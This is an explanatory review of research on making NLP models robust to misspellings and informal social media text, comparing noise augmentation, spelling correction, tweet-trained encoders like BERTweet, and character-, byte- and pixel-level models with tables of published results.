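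The third step is safe only if a reader could still work out the right label. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, assume that a reader can do so when up to about 20% of characters are wrong. They trained systems to find names in news text, set the noise rate at 10%, and made insertions, deletions and replacements equally likely.

During training, a program adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. With noise augmentation, the loss has two parts:

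loss = L(clean text, label) + α × L(noisy text, label)

L is the ordinary loss for one version of the sentence, and α sets how much the noisy version counts. At α = 1, both versions count equally.

Namysl and colleagues also tried a loss that rewards the model for giving the same output for both versions. It uses the label only for the clean sentence:

loss = L(clean text, label) + α × (sum of D over all words)

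D = sum over all labels of R × log(R / Q)

R is the probability the model gives a label when the sentence is clean, and Q is the probability it gives the same label when the sentence is noisy. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that for a word in the clean sentence, the model gives 90% to "place" and 10% to "organisation". If it gives 60% and 40% in the noisy version, D is about 0.23. If it gives 10% and 90%, D rises to about 1.76, so the program makes a larger correction.

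The table shows BERT's F1 scores for finding names. The researchers took their misspellings from two published lists and altered every word that had an entry, so the noise was much denser than in ordinary posts. The scanning errors imitate the mistakes of a program that reads printed pages.

| Training | Clean text | Scanning errors | Misspellings, first list | Misspellings, second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
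| Clean text only | 90.91 | 68.23 | 65.65 | 85.07 |
| Noisy copies with labels | 90.84 | 79.34 | 75.44 | 86.21 |
| Reward for equal outputs | 90.95 | 78.22 | 73.46 | 86.52 |

Both methods left the score on clean text almost unchanged. On the first list of misspellings, training on labelled copies recovered about 10 of the 25 points lost, and rewarding the model for equal outputs recovered about 8.

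In this experiment, the researchers kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a smaller network that took its vectors as input. The vectors of misspelled words must therefore contain usable information that a network trained on clean text doesn't use. Fine-tuning BERT as well might recover more.

The exact settings mattered little. In tests with a different encoder, noise rates between 10% and 30% and values of α between 0.5 and 2 worked best, while α = 5 lowered the score on clean text. Training on the real distribution of scanning errors was at most slightly better than training on random ones. A follow-up, *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021), used more realistic errors, which raised accuracy on noisy text but lowered it on clean text. Training on labelled copies again generally worked better than rewarding equal outputs.

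### Misspelled requests to a booking system

*On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021), a paper from Amazon, tested noise augmentation on a fully fine-tuned BERT. It used two datasets of requests to automated assistants: ATIS, which covers air travel, and Snips, which has more varied commands. For each request, the model had to identify the intent, such as asking for a fare, and label the slots, which are details such as the departure city or the time of day.

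The researchers misspelled 15% of the words in the test requests, using lists of errors that people had made. For the training data, they used a program that altered 20% of words, mostly by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by inserting one. They also tried adding noise earlier, by continuing BERT's pre-training on books and Wikipedia with 5% of the text misspelled. The table gives F1 for slots, averaged over three training runs.

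| Where the model met noise | ATIS, clean | ATIS, misspelled | Snips, clean | Snips, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95.6 | 87.0 | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| Pre-training only | 95.6 | 86.8 | 96.6 | 91.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 95.5 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 95.3 |
| Both | 95.5 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 95.1 |

Adding noise during fine-tuning recovered 85% of the lost performance on ATIS and 80% on Snips. This is strong evidence for the method, because the artificial errors in training differed from the human ones in the test. The gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the noise rate that best balanced results on the clean and noisy test sets, when they should have used separate data.

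Adding noise to pre-training did not improve results on ATIS and barely improved them on Snips. The comparison was uneven, since the pre-training noise was only a quarter as dense and the extra training lasted just 9,500 steps, compared with about 950,000 for the full pre-training of BERTweet, the encoder trained on tweets. Fine-tuning on clean requests may also have undone whatever BERT had learned about misspellings. *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022) describes a more ambitious approach, which adds noise in several languages during pre-training and combines it with contrastive learning, which trains a model to give related texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones.

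Misspellings had much less effect on intent accuracy, which fell from 98.8% to 97.3% on ATIS and from 99.0% to 98.7% on Snips. The other words in a request usually reveal the intent, but the label for "nite" depends on that word itself.

Writing every request in capitals did far more damage. Slot F1 fell to 16.2 on ATIS and 5.0 on Snips, because capitals break words into many pieces in cased BERT too. When half the words in the training copies were in capitals, the scores recovered to 94.9 and 90.0. A system that receives angry customer messages should therefore be trained on text that includes capitals, which is very easy to arrange.

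Augmentation seems to help less with abbreviations that are missing from the training copies. On Snips, it restored intent accuracy completely, from 96.9% to 98.3%. On ATIS, it raised accuracy only from 86.5% to 88.9%, short of the 96.6% on clean requests. ATIS abbreviations are often specific to travel, such as "tix" for "tickets", and the training copies contained only 40% of those in the test, compared with 74% for Snips. Each test had only about 100 requests, so the percentages are rough, but the missing abbreviations plausibly explain the weaker recovery on ATIS. A model can learn what "tix" means from examples that contain it, but not from examples of other abbreviations. Augmentation also can't restore what the tokeniser has discarded, which is why it helped Aluguvelly's smaller model more with filler words than with emojis.

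The method also works outside English. *Beyond Clean Text*, the Bangla event detection study, trained encoders on a mix of clean text and error-filled speech recognition transcripts. This considerably narrowed the gap between encoders and large generative models on noisy text.

### Why BERT still struggled in the 2020 experiment

In a 2020 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, BERT also trained on noisy text but still lost 19 points of F1 on SST-2 when 10% of characters were replaced. Much of the difference from the results above is due to the amount of noise. Replacing 10% of characters misspells about 41% of five-letter words. Krone and colleagues misspelled only 15% of words, which for five-letter words means replacing about 3% of characters. With 2.5% of characters replaced, Kumar and colleagues' model lost only three points.

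Kumar and colleagues also left clean copies of the sentences out of the training data, so BERT had to learn what makes a review positive from noisy text alone. Noise augmentation keeps both versions, so BERT trains on "wonderful" spelled both correctly and incorrectly, with the same label.

The 2020 experiment also doesn't show whether training on noise helped, because Kumar and colleagues didn't give the same noisy sentences to a model trained on clean text. Such a model might have scored well below 0.70. Their results show that heavy noise destroys information that training can't fully restore, but augmentation could still produce large gains at lower noise rates.

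### Training on noise, or correcting first?

Náplava and colleagues compared training on noise with correcting the text before the model reads it. Their corrector was a neural system that fixes grammar as well as spelling. For the noise-trained models, they mixed the original training data with copies altered according to their error profiles, and kept the number of training steps the same. They did this for grammatical analysis (tagging and parsing), finding names, and translating from Czech to English.

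Correction worked better for grammatical analysis and for finding names, where labelled data are scarce. Training on noise worked better for translation, which had a larger model and far more data. The difference, again measured by overlap with human translations, was large in the test on real Czech sentences from an online translation service.

| Translation system | Original sentences | Sentences corrected by hand |
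|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Same system, with automatic correction first | 44.1 | 50.4 |
| Trained on clean and noisy text | 47.0 | 50.5 |

Errors lowered the score by 7.6 points. Training on noisy text recovered 3.7 of those points, while automatic correction recovered only 0.8. Both methods lowered the score on clean sentences by about half a point.

The researchers had predicted this pattern. With few labelled examples, a model can make only a few passes over them before it starts to memorise them, so it has little chance to learn both the task and how to handle errors. A separate corrector can learn about errors from other text. With plenty of data, a single model can learn both, and it avoids the mistakes a corrector makes when it changes words that were already right.

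Three tasks are too few to establish this explanation, though it is reasonable. The translation system differed from the others in size and output as well as in the amount of data. The comparison also left out sentence classification, the most common use of BERT on posts. The booking requests suggest that noise training can work with small datasets. Augmentation recovered most of the loss on ATIS, which is small enough that 40 passes through it, including testing, took about 11 minutes.

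A corrector also has to be accurate to help. When Namysl and colleagues ran a spelling checker before their name-finding system, it brought no benefit and even lowered accuracy on clean text. Náplava and colleagues used one of the best correctors available for Czech and German, and few languages have anything comparable.

Both remedies outperformed the untreated model once the share of tokens with errors passed a threshold, which varied by task but was at most 5%. In ordinary English tweets, 6.9% of words are non-standard, which is probably near or above that threshold, although the two figures count different things. Neither remedy is likely to be worth the effort for well-edited posts, such as company announcements.

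Náplava and colleagues varied the error rate of the training text for grammatical analysis in Czech, and got the best results when it roughly matched that of the test text. An engineer can estimate the error rate of social media posts by correcting a few hundred by hand and counting the changes.

### BERTweet

Noise augmentation adds artificial errors to existing text, while pre-training on social media posts also exposes the model to a platform's slang, jokes, abbreviations and subjects. The best-known encoder trained this way is BERTweet, which Nguyen and colleagues built with the same architecture as BERT-base and pre-trained with RoBERTa's method.

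BERTweet was trained on 850 million English tweets, or about 16 billion words. Nearly all date from January 2012 to August 2019, and the other five million are about COVID-19 and date from early 2020. The training data excludes retweets and contains only tweets of 10 to 64 words. The model's vocabulary of 64,000 entries was built from these tweets, and an average tweet becomes 25 tokens. Training took about four weeks on eight processors.

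With soft cleaning, BERTweet beat RoBERTa-base on all seven collections of tweets in the dictionary experiment. The largest gains were 4.3 points in finding the new and unusual names in WNUT17 and 3.6 points in detecting irony. Sentiment analysis improved by 1.6 points and part-of-speech tagging by 1.4 to 2.3 points. RoBERTa had trained on twice as much text, so BERTweet's gains don't come from having more training text.

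A larger general model can make up some of the difference. RoBERTa-large, with nearly three times as many parameters, beat BERTweet by 0.4 points on WNUT17 and by 3.3 on the similar WNUT16 collection. BERTweet still did better on sentiment and irony. BERTweet is cheaper to run for classifying millions of posts, but a large general encoder is also worth testing if the main task is finding names.

### Vocabulary, topics or style?

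BERTweet's advantage could come from its vocabulary, from training on the topics people discuss on Twitter, or from training on the way they write there. The evidence suggests that the vocabulary is not the source.

*TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of seven tweet classification tasks, compares three versions of RoBERTa: the original, the original trained further on 60 million tweets with the same tokeniser, and a version trained from scratch on only those tweets with a tokeniser built for them. The paper's overall scores use only the run that did best on the validation data for each task. Averaging the three runs reported for each task gives a more cautious figure.

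| Version of RoBERTa | Overall score, selected runs | Overall score, average of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.3 | 61.7 |
| Original plus 60 million tweets, old tokeniser | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| Tweets only, new tokeniser | 61.0 | 60.9 |

Continued training helped in both columns, although the gain drops from 3.9 points to 2.0 when all the runs count. RoBERTa can therefore benefit from tweets without a new vocabulary. The third version did no better than the original because it was trained on only 3.6 gigabytes of text, compared with 160 for the original and 80 for BERTweet. Training from scratch makes sense only with an enormous collection of posts. For most teams, continuing to train an existing encoder is better, and Barbieri and colleagues estimated the cost at $4,000.

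The new tokeniser also shortened tweets only slightly. It reduced the token count by 6.8% on tweets about hate speech, which contain many insults, but by only 1.4% on the sentiment tweets and 0.5% on tweets that take a position on a political question.

Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) ran a more direct test in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, changing only the vocabulary. They built tokenisers from tweets, Wikipedia and medical abstracts, then trained a separate BERT with each one on the same mixed collection of text. The table shows average accuracy on four GLUE tasks, and on deciding whether two texts have the same author.

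| Source of the vocabulary | GLUE, clean | GLUE with typos | Same author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 81.1 | 68.7 | 83.4 |
| Wikipedia | 80.7 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| Medical abstracts | 80.8 | 68.9 | 81.7 |

A vocabulary built from tweets handled typos no better than one built from medical abstracts. The tweet vocabulary contains "lmao" as a single token, but no vocabulary has an entry for most random misspellings. The tweet vocabulary did help with identifying authors, where a spelling such as "lmao" is a clue.

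In a second round, the researchers trained the models on books and web pages. The model with the Twitter vocabulary scored 70.4 on text with typos, compared with 68.9 for the Wikipedia vocabulary and 69.4 for the one built from medical abstracts. The researchers trained only one model with each tokeniser, so a difference of one point could easily be due to chance.

If the vocabulary explains little of BERTweet's advantage, most of it must come from pre-training on so many tweets. *Sentiment analysis in tweets* (2021) supports this. It gave BERT, RoBERTa and BERTweet further pre-training on unlabelled tweets in samples of different sizes. BERT did best with 250,000 tweets, and RoBERTa with 250,000 or 1.5 million, depending on the measure. BERTweet did best with only 5,000 or 25,000, presumably because it had little left to learn from tweets.

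Topic and style are harder to separate, because people who write about a football match on Twitter also write in a Twitter style. In the dictionary experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, replacing words like "ppl" and "tmrw" with standard ones reduced BERTweet's average lead over RoBERTa-base across the seven collections only from 2.4 points to 2.0. This suggests that understanding such words is not BERTweet's main advantage.

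About four-fifths of the advantage therefore remained after the dictionaries were applied. The share unrelated to spelling is probably lower, because the old dictionaries missed many non-standard words. But the result suggests that BERTweet benefits more from exposure to the names, subjects and conventions of Twitter than to its spellings. The sizes of the gains on individual tasks fit this too, since a model needs familiarity with what people talk about to find new names, and with how they joke to detect irony.

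A cleaner test would train one encoder on the original posts and another on the same posts with every non-standard word carefully replaced by its standard form. Any difference between the encoders would then be due to the wording, not the topics.

### Typos in a model that knows Twitter

*Catch Me If You Can* found no meaningful difference in how well ordinary BERT and a RoBERTa pre-trained on 58 million tweets handled typos. The paper included this RoBERTa because its training data contained millions of typos, so it might be expected to resist them. The typos were added to tweets that express a position on an issue, for example by shuffling letters, inserting spaces or writing "w0men" for "women". The two models did differ in the paper's test with altered hashtags.

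This is probably because "ppl" and popular hashtags appear constantly in the pre-training data, while a slip such as "natuee" may appear only once. The evidence here suggests that models trained on posts learn the language of the domain, including its common respellings, but are not much better at interpreting misspellings that weren't in their training data.

The two remedies are therefore complementary. Pre-training on posts teaches the model names, slang and tone, while noise augmentation gives it practice with damaged words. An engineer could fine-tune BERTweet on clean and misspelled copies of the same posts. None of these studies tested that combination, but there is no obvious reason the gains would cancel out.

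### Newer models and older posts

Researchers have since trained encoders on more recent tweets and in more languages. TimeLMs is a series of RoBERTa models trained on tweets up to 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022. XLM-T, Bernice and TwHIN-BERT are multilingual. Twitter's researchers also trained TwHIN-BERT to predict which tweets the same people would engage with. SuperTweetEval, a 2023 benchmark, covers a wider range of tasks than its 2020 predecessor.

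BERTweet is still in use. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) fine-tunes it on 736 hand-labelled messages to detect the position each one takes. The choice is understandable with so few labels, since BERTweet has already learned a good deal about how people argue online. But it learned this from Twitter, not Telegram, and its pretraining data ends in March 2020, so it doesn't cover later events.

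How much this matters depends on the task. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) fine-tuned ten encoders, including RoBERTa, BERTweet, Bernice and TimeLMs, on older labelled tweets and tested them on newer ones. It then repeated the training with the same number of examples, including some from the test period. The difference between the two scores shows how much performance the models lost by training only on older posts.

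| Task | Older training tweets | Test tweets | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | September 2013 to March 2015 | March 2015 | 4.5 |
| Finding names | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2.4 |
| Deciding what a name refers to | February 2020 to August 2021 | August to November 2021 | 1.7 |
| Topic | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 0.8 |
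| Sentiment | February 2014 to December 2016 | 2018 | −0.1 |

Sentiment analysis had the longest gap between training and test data, but performance didn't drop. People had adopted new slang by 2018, but they still expressed likes and dislikes with enough of the older words for the model to recognise them. Performance dropped on the tasks that depend on names and events. A model can't easily tell that a tweet is about a television series if the series didn't exist when annotators labelled the training data.

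The figure for hate speech is a misleading measure of ageing. All the test tweets come from eleven days in March 2015, and the examples that were hardest for the models concern contestants on the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. Training on tweets from the same days taught the models about one particular argument. The share of hateful tweets also differed between the two training sets. When the researchers equalised it, the average benefit of newer examples fell from 5.2% to 3.1%.

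Pre-training an encoder on more recent posts didn't solve the problem. If it had, encoders whose pre-training covered the test period should have gained much less from newer labelled examples than encoders whose pre-training ended earlier. Instead, the two groups gained about the same. Their scores rose by 3.5% and 3.8% respectively for finding names, and by 2.1% and 1.9% for deciding what a name refers to.

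An encoder's pretraining text may mention a new series many times without the encoder learning to label the title as a name. Labelled examples train it to do that directly. For a classifier that has been running for a year or two, labelling a sample of recent posts and fine-tuning again is therefore a better first step than switching to a newer encoder.

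## Do models that read characters, bytes or pixels do better?

Noise augmentation helps a model cope with fragmented words, but the tokeniser still fragments them. Several models have no such tokeniser and instead read characters, bytes or images of text. They generally lose less accuracy to misspellings than comparable models that read pieces of words. However, some are much slower, and PIXEL, which reads images, performs so much worse than BERT on clean text that it overtakes BERT only when typos are very common, if at all.

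### Four ways to read "natuee"

El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, kept most of BERT's design but replaced its table of word pieces. Their model builds one vector for each whole word:

1. It converts the word's letters to bytes, up to a limit of 50, and looks up a short vector of 16 numbers for each.
2. Small filters slide along the word, looking at between one and seven bytes at a time. Each filter learns to respond to a certain pattern, which might be "nat".
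3. The model keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever in the word it occurred.
4. A few more layers turn these responses into a vector of 768 numbers, the same size as BERT's.

A filter that detects "nat" responds to both "nature" and "natuee", so the two words' vectors can be similar. The misspelled word still takes up one position, so the positions of the words after it don't change.

*CANINE* (2021) describes an encoder that reads single characters. Because this input is several times longer than BERT's, the model shortens it before the deep layers, using filters that merge each group of neighbouring characters into one vector. One version uses a tokeniser in pre-training to choose what the model has to predict, but its input is still characters.

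ByT5, the model behind the ÚFAL normaliser, reads text as bytes, so its vocabulary table needs only 256 rows and a few special ones (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021). Unlike BERT, which is only an encoder, ByT5 also has a decoder, which writes the answer as text. Its encoder has three times as many layers as its decoder. Xue and colleagues suspect the encoder needs this depth because it has to learn which spellings go with which meanings, a job the vocabulary table does in other models.

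PIXEL draws the text as an image, cuts the image into patches and reads them in order. In pre-training, the model has to reconstruct patches that are hidden from it.

| Model | "nature" | "natuee" | Grinning face emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | One token | "nat", "##ue", "##e" | [UNK] |
| CharacterBERT | One vector built from six letters | One vector, with five of the six letters unchanged | One vector built from four bytes |
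| CANINE | Six characters | Six characters, one of them different | One character |
| ByT5 | Six bytes | Six bytes, one of them different | Four bytes |
| PIXEL | A picture of the word | Nearly the same picture | A picture of the face, if the font has one |

All four alternatives can therefore distinguish a grinning emoji from a crying one, which BERT can't. But they may not have learned what either emoji means. PIXEL, for example, was trained on Wikipedia and books, which would have contained very few emojis.

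### The first tests

El Boukkouri and colleagues tested CharacterBERT on MedNLI, a version of the inference task that uses clinical text. They pre-trained it and an ordinary BERT on the same general and medical collections. A program then misspelled words in the test set by adding, removing or replacing a letter, or swapping two letters.

CharacterBERT was less than one point ahead on clean text and about five points ahead when 40% of the words were misspelled. Training on misspelled text helped both models, but CharacterBERT stayed ahead, so reading letters seems to add something that this training doesn't.

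It is hard to say whether the gain would be larger or smaller on social media. WordPiece splits a medical term such as "paracetamol" into four pieces even when it is spelled correctly, so a typo may leave some of them intact. Posts contain more common words that WordPiece keeps as a single token, and a wrong letter disrupts those most.

Xue and colleagues compared ByT5 with mT5, a similar model that reads pieces of words, on XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI. They used versions with 1.23 billion parameters each, more than ten times as many as the smaller standard BERT. They trained both models on English examples and tested them in English and other languages. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost.

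| Change to the text | mT5, trained on clean text | ByT5, trained on clean text | mT5, trained on the same noise | ByT5, trained on the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters deleted | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Capitals at random | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| Capitals with spaces between letters | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |

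ByT5 lost less in every case. It started slightly lower, at 79.7% against 81.1%, but scored higher when 10% of characters were deleted, at 68.3% against 62.8%.

Repeated letters did less harm than missing ones, although they affected more words. Repetition keeps all the original letters in order, and ByT5's byte-level input preserves them. This is encouraging for spellings such as "yesssss", though people usually stretch one letter of one word, whereas the program repeated letters throughout the text.

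Random capitals hurt mT5's performance more when it had been trained on them than when it hadn't. This may be because what it learned about broken English words didn't carry over to other languages, whose words break differently.

The best evidence on CANINE is the controlled comparison by Tao and colleagues, in which reading characters instead of pieces of words prevented at least a third of the drop in performance on sentence similarity.

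### PIXEL against BERT

*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (October 2026) fine-tuned PIXEL and BERT on only clean examples, 24,000 from each of SST-2 and MNLI, then tested them on text with keyboard typos added by a generator called MulTypo. The comparison is fairly even because both models had learned English mainly from Wikipedia and books.

At a typo rate of 40%, PIXEL lost 3.5% of its accuracy on clean text on SST-2 and 7.2% on MNLI, while BERT lost 20.4% and 23.7%. The typos lengthened BERT's input but shortened PIXEL's by about 1%, probably because missing letters made the image slightly shorter.

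These relative drops hide how far behind PIXEL started. The next table gives the accuracy itself, in per cent, and adds RoBERTa.

| Typo rate | BERT, SST-2 | PIXEL, SST-2 | RoBERTa, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | PIXEL, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 85.5 | 93.9 | 76.2 | 62.2 | 83.2 |
| 5% | 89.9 | 85.2 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 60.9 | 81.2 |
| 10% | 87.5 | 85.1 | 91.6 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 77.4 |
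| 20% | 84.2 | 81.7 | 89.0 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 73.5 | 82.6 | 86.1 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 67.2 |

On SST-2, PIXEL overtakes BERT between 20% and 40% noise, at about 24% by linear interpolation. On MNLI, BERT stays ahead, though by only 0.3 points at 40%.

The growth in BERT's input suggests that these typo rates are percentages of words. If so, ordinary English tweets, in which 6.9% of words are non-standard, are far below the rate at which BERT loses its lead. At a typo rate of 5%, BERT is ahead by nearly five points on SST-2 and nearly thirteen on MNLI.

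RoBERTa beat PIXEL at every rate on both tasks. It was also pre-trained on far more text, so this doesn't show that pieces of words are a better input than pixels. Of the two available models, though, RoBERTa is still the better choice for noisy English text.

PIXEL resists typos better than BERT even after accounting for its low starting accuracy. Guessing would score about 50% on SST-2 and 33% on MNLI. At the highest typo rate, BERT lost 44% of the accuracy it had above guessing on SST-2 and 42% on MNLI, while PIXEL lost 8% and 15%.

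Relative drops in accuracy can be misleading, as a very small version of PIXEL shows. It lost only half a point on MNLI, the smallest drop of the eight models in the study. But its accuracy on clean text was only 36.4%, so it had learned almost nothing that typos could damage.

Reading pixels doesn't guarantee a small loss either. PIXEL-M4, which was pre-trained on four languages and draws two characters per patch, lost 7.8 points on SST-2, the same as RoBERTa, which started from a much higher score.

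### Harder to train

PIXEL is also much less reliable to fine-tune. The researchers trained both models on 24,000 MNLI examples at six learning rates, which set how much training adjusts the model after each batch. They tried each rate with ten random starts, stopped each run after ten passes through the data, and counted it as successful if the model fit its training examples at least moderately well.

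All 60 BERT runs succeeded, compared with 33 of the 60 PIXEL runs. Every PIXEL run failed at the lowest and highest learning rates, as did one or two runs in ten at each of the four rates in between. Raising the learning rate from 0.00004 to 0.00005 cut PIXEL's average accuracy on new examples from 61.4% to 36.4%, while BERT's stayed at about 77%.

PIXEL can also seem to be failing for many passes through the training data before it starts to learn. In one run, its accuracy stayed between 33% and 38% for ten passes, then rose to 55.7% by the fifteenth and 62.2% by the twenty-fifth. In a longer experiment, seven of ten PIXEL runs worked, and they typically did best after 21 passes. BERT needed only three, so an engineer who used its usual schedule would have stopped training PIXEL too early.

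The need for labelled data may be a bigger obstacle for most teams. The table shows average accuracy on SST-2 after the same number of training steps, so only the number of distinct examples varies. The averages come from three runs, except PIXEL's last figure, which comes from ten.

| Labelled reviews | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 89.9% | 65.9% |
| 8,000 | 91.9% | 77.9% |
| 24,000 | 92.6% | 83.2% |

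Even with 24,000 reviews, two of the ten PIXEL runs reached only about 68%, while the others reached between 86% and 88%. All ten fitted their training examples almost perfectly, so training accuracy could not identify the two weak runs. A team needs a separate set of labelled posts to do that.

One explanation is that PIXEL's pre-training teaches it less that is directly useful for classification, because rebuilding a hidden image patch is partly a drawing task. When the researchers froze each encoder and trained only a simple classifier on its output, BERT reached 86.1% on SST-2 and PIXEL 66.7%. Fine-tuning the whole model added 6 points for BERT and 19 for PIXEL.

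Fine-tuning PIXEL on a different task first can prevent failed runs on MNLI. The researchers tested this on two random starts that had repeatedly failed. Without the extra training, only one of ten MNLI runs succeeded, compared with all ten after training on pairs of paraphrases and nine of ten after training on just 860 Bible verses sorted by topic. The two starts were chosen because they had failed before, so PIXEL's usual failure rate is much lower than nine in ten.

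### What the tokeniser alone explains

Most of the pairs compared above, including PIXEL and BERT, differ in more than their input. *TokSuite*, a study from December 2025, trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokeniser. Each had about a billion parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables, and any token that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same vector in each. One model read bytes as ByT5 does, one used multilingual BERT's WordPiece, and one used GPT-2's byte-level BPE, which is essentially the same as RoBERTa's.

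These are generative models, so the results may not carry over fully to encoders. The main test has 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, each with four possible answers. Native speakers translated them into four other languages and wrote altered versions. The table gives the relative percentage drops for some of the English alterations.

| Change | Bytes | WordPiece | Byte-level BPE | Average of all 14 |
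|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 6 | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Missing letters | 9 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Neighbouring keys | 19 | 24 | 20 | 18 |
| Typos such as "doctro" | 17 | 11 | 18 | 15 |
| Letters repeated for emphasis | 11 | 18 | 28 | 21 |
| Emojis in place of words | 32 | 29 | 26 | 24 |

The byte model did well on spelling errors and stretched words, was average on keyboard slips and typos, and was worse than average on emojis. But most of these differences are small. The English part has 1,180 examples and 42 types of change, or about 28 per type, so a single answer can move a score by three or four points.

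The emoji results also don't fit a simple rule. The researchers argue that having emojis in the vocabulary leads to good results, and the tokeniser with a single token for a national flag had the smallest drop, at 11%. But GPT-2's tokeniser, which they also count as having emojis in its vocabulary, did slightly worse than average.

The byte model trained on less than a quarter as much text as the WordPiece model, because all fourteen models trained on the same number of tokens and a byte is much smaller than a piece of a word. This probably hurt its accuracy on clean questions more than its robustness, since the average drops of four other models barely changed when the researchers retrained them on equal amounts of text.

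TokenMonster, which has a list of 32,000 English tokens, had the smallest average drop across all languages and types of change, at 17%, compared with 22% for the tokeniser that reads bytes and 24% for WordPiece. It represents a word in much the same way with or without a capital letter or a space in front, so the model gets more consistent input.

Here too, the relative drops make the weaker models look better. On unaltered questions, TokenMonster's model averaged 76%, the byte model 80% and the WordPiece model 83%. Applying the average drops to these scores leaves all three at about 62% or 63%. This calculation is rough because the averages weight the types of question differently, but it suggests that TokenMonster's model had a smaller drop because it started with a lower score, and that it did no better than the others on altered questions.

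Newer byte-level models group bytes into larger units internally to avoid long inputs. *TokSuite* includes two of them, the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) and Bolmo. The one-billion-parameter BLT lost 6% on noisy English questions, compared with 8% for Llama 3.2, an ordinary model of about the same size. The small version of Bolmo lost 23%, more than any of the fourteen controlled models, and a seven-billion-parameter version lost 11%.

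The researchers suggest that such models learn their own way of dividing text from mostly clean data, which brings back some of a tokeniser's weaknesses. This is plausible but unproven, because these models also differ in their training. The small Bolmo answered only 65% of the clean English questions correctly, so its relative drop is also unreliable.

### Speed and length

How much computation a model needs without a tokeniser depends mostly on how long the input becomes. In *TokSuite*, an average English word took 4.4 tokens as bytes and 1.15 with multilingual BERT's WordPiece. Every layer processes each token, and attention compares every token with every other, so attention's computation grows with the square of the length.

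ByT5 is also slower because its layers are wider and have to run for every byte. In the 582-million-parameter mT5, about two-thirds of the parameters belong to the vocabulary table, and looking up a row there takes almost no computation. Xue and colleagues moved those parameters into ByT5's layers. At this size, mT5 handled 5,157 XNLI examples per second and ByT5 handled 687, making ByT5 7.5 times slower. Across all sizes, it was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower.

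They call this close to a worst case, because the input is a pair of sentences and the answer is a single digit. Classifying posts is much the same, since the input is a short text and the output is a label. ByT5 compares better on tasks with longer answers or very short inputs. It was only 1.5 to 2.6 times slower when converting single words from one script to another.

CharacterBERT avoids most of this extra computation because each word takes up only one position. On five medical tasks, its running time ranged from 29% less than BERT's to 11% more. Fine-tuning took 19% longer on average, and pre-training took 55 hours instead of 26.5, though a team that downloads the finished model can skip pre-training. *CANINE* also reports a speed comparable to BERT's.

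These two are therefore more practical than ByT5 for sorting large numbers of posts. CharacterBERT's public models were trained on general and medical English, so a team would have to test whether its advantage with typos outweighs BERTweet's advantage from training on tweets.

### Results on real posts

Most of these experiments used noise that a program or a researcher had added to clean text. An exception used TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets that had appeared in news articles. Xue and colleagues scored the models' answers by how many words they shared with human answers. With 582 million parameters, ByT5 scored 68.7 and mT5 scored 61.3. With 12.9 billion, the largest size, the scores were closer, at 72.0 and 70.8.

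ByT5 seems to be better than mT5 at writing short answers in general, so its lead on TweetQA is weak evidence that it copes better with the messy language of tweets. It also beat mT5 at summarising news and at answering questions that require arithmetic. For the 1.23-billion-parameter versions, the gap was about 16 points on the arithmetic questions and only 2 on TweetQA. TweetQA also has no corrected version of its tweets to show how much their spelling affected either model's score, and tweets that journalists choose to quote may be tidier than most.

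ByT5 did far better than mT5 at normalising real posts, which is better evidence that reading bytes helps. But normalisation is where a model that processes individual letters should have its greatest advantage, because the task requires writing out the exact letters of each word, whereas classification only requires understanding the post well enough to choose a label.

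## Are larger language models less easily disturbed?

Like BERT, most large generative models read text as pieces of words, so a typo breaks up their input in much the same way. But they have far more parameters and were trained on far more web text, including text with typos. Larger models usually lose less accuracy to noise than smaller ones from the same family, but no model tested so far is immune. The newest large model tested is GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. There seem to be no comparable tests of the strongest models of late 2026, and the results below may not apply to them.

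### Typing errors in several languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, introduced MulTypo, the program that generated the typos in the comparison of PIXEL and BERT. It imitates a person typing on a physical keyboard:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the chosen rate, so a 50-word text gets five typos at 10%.
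2. It picks a word at random, favouring long ones. A 16-letter word is twice as likely to be picked as a four-letter word.
3. It picks a letter, never the first and more often one near the end.
4. It replaces the letter with its neighbour on the same row of keys, adds an extra letter, deletes the letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands.

At least 15 people per language judged whether MulTypo's output looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10 of its 15 sentences, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard. In Arabic, MulTypo did no better than that program.

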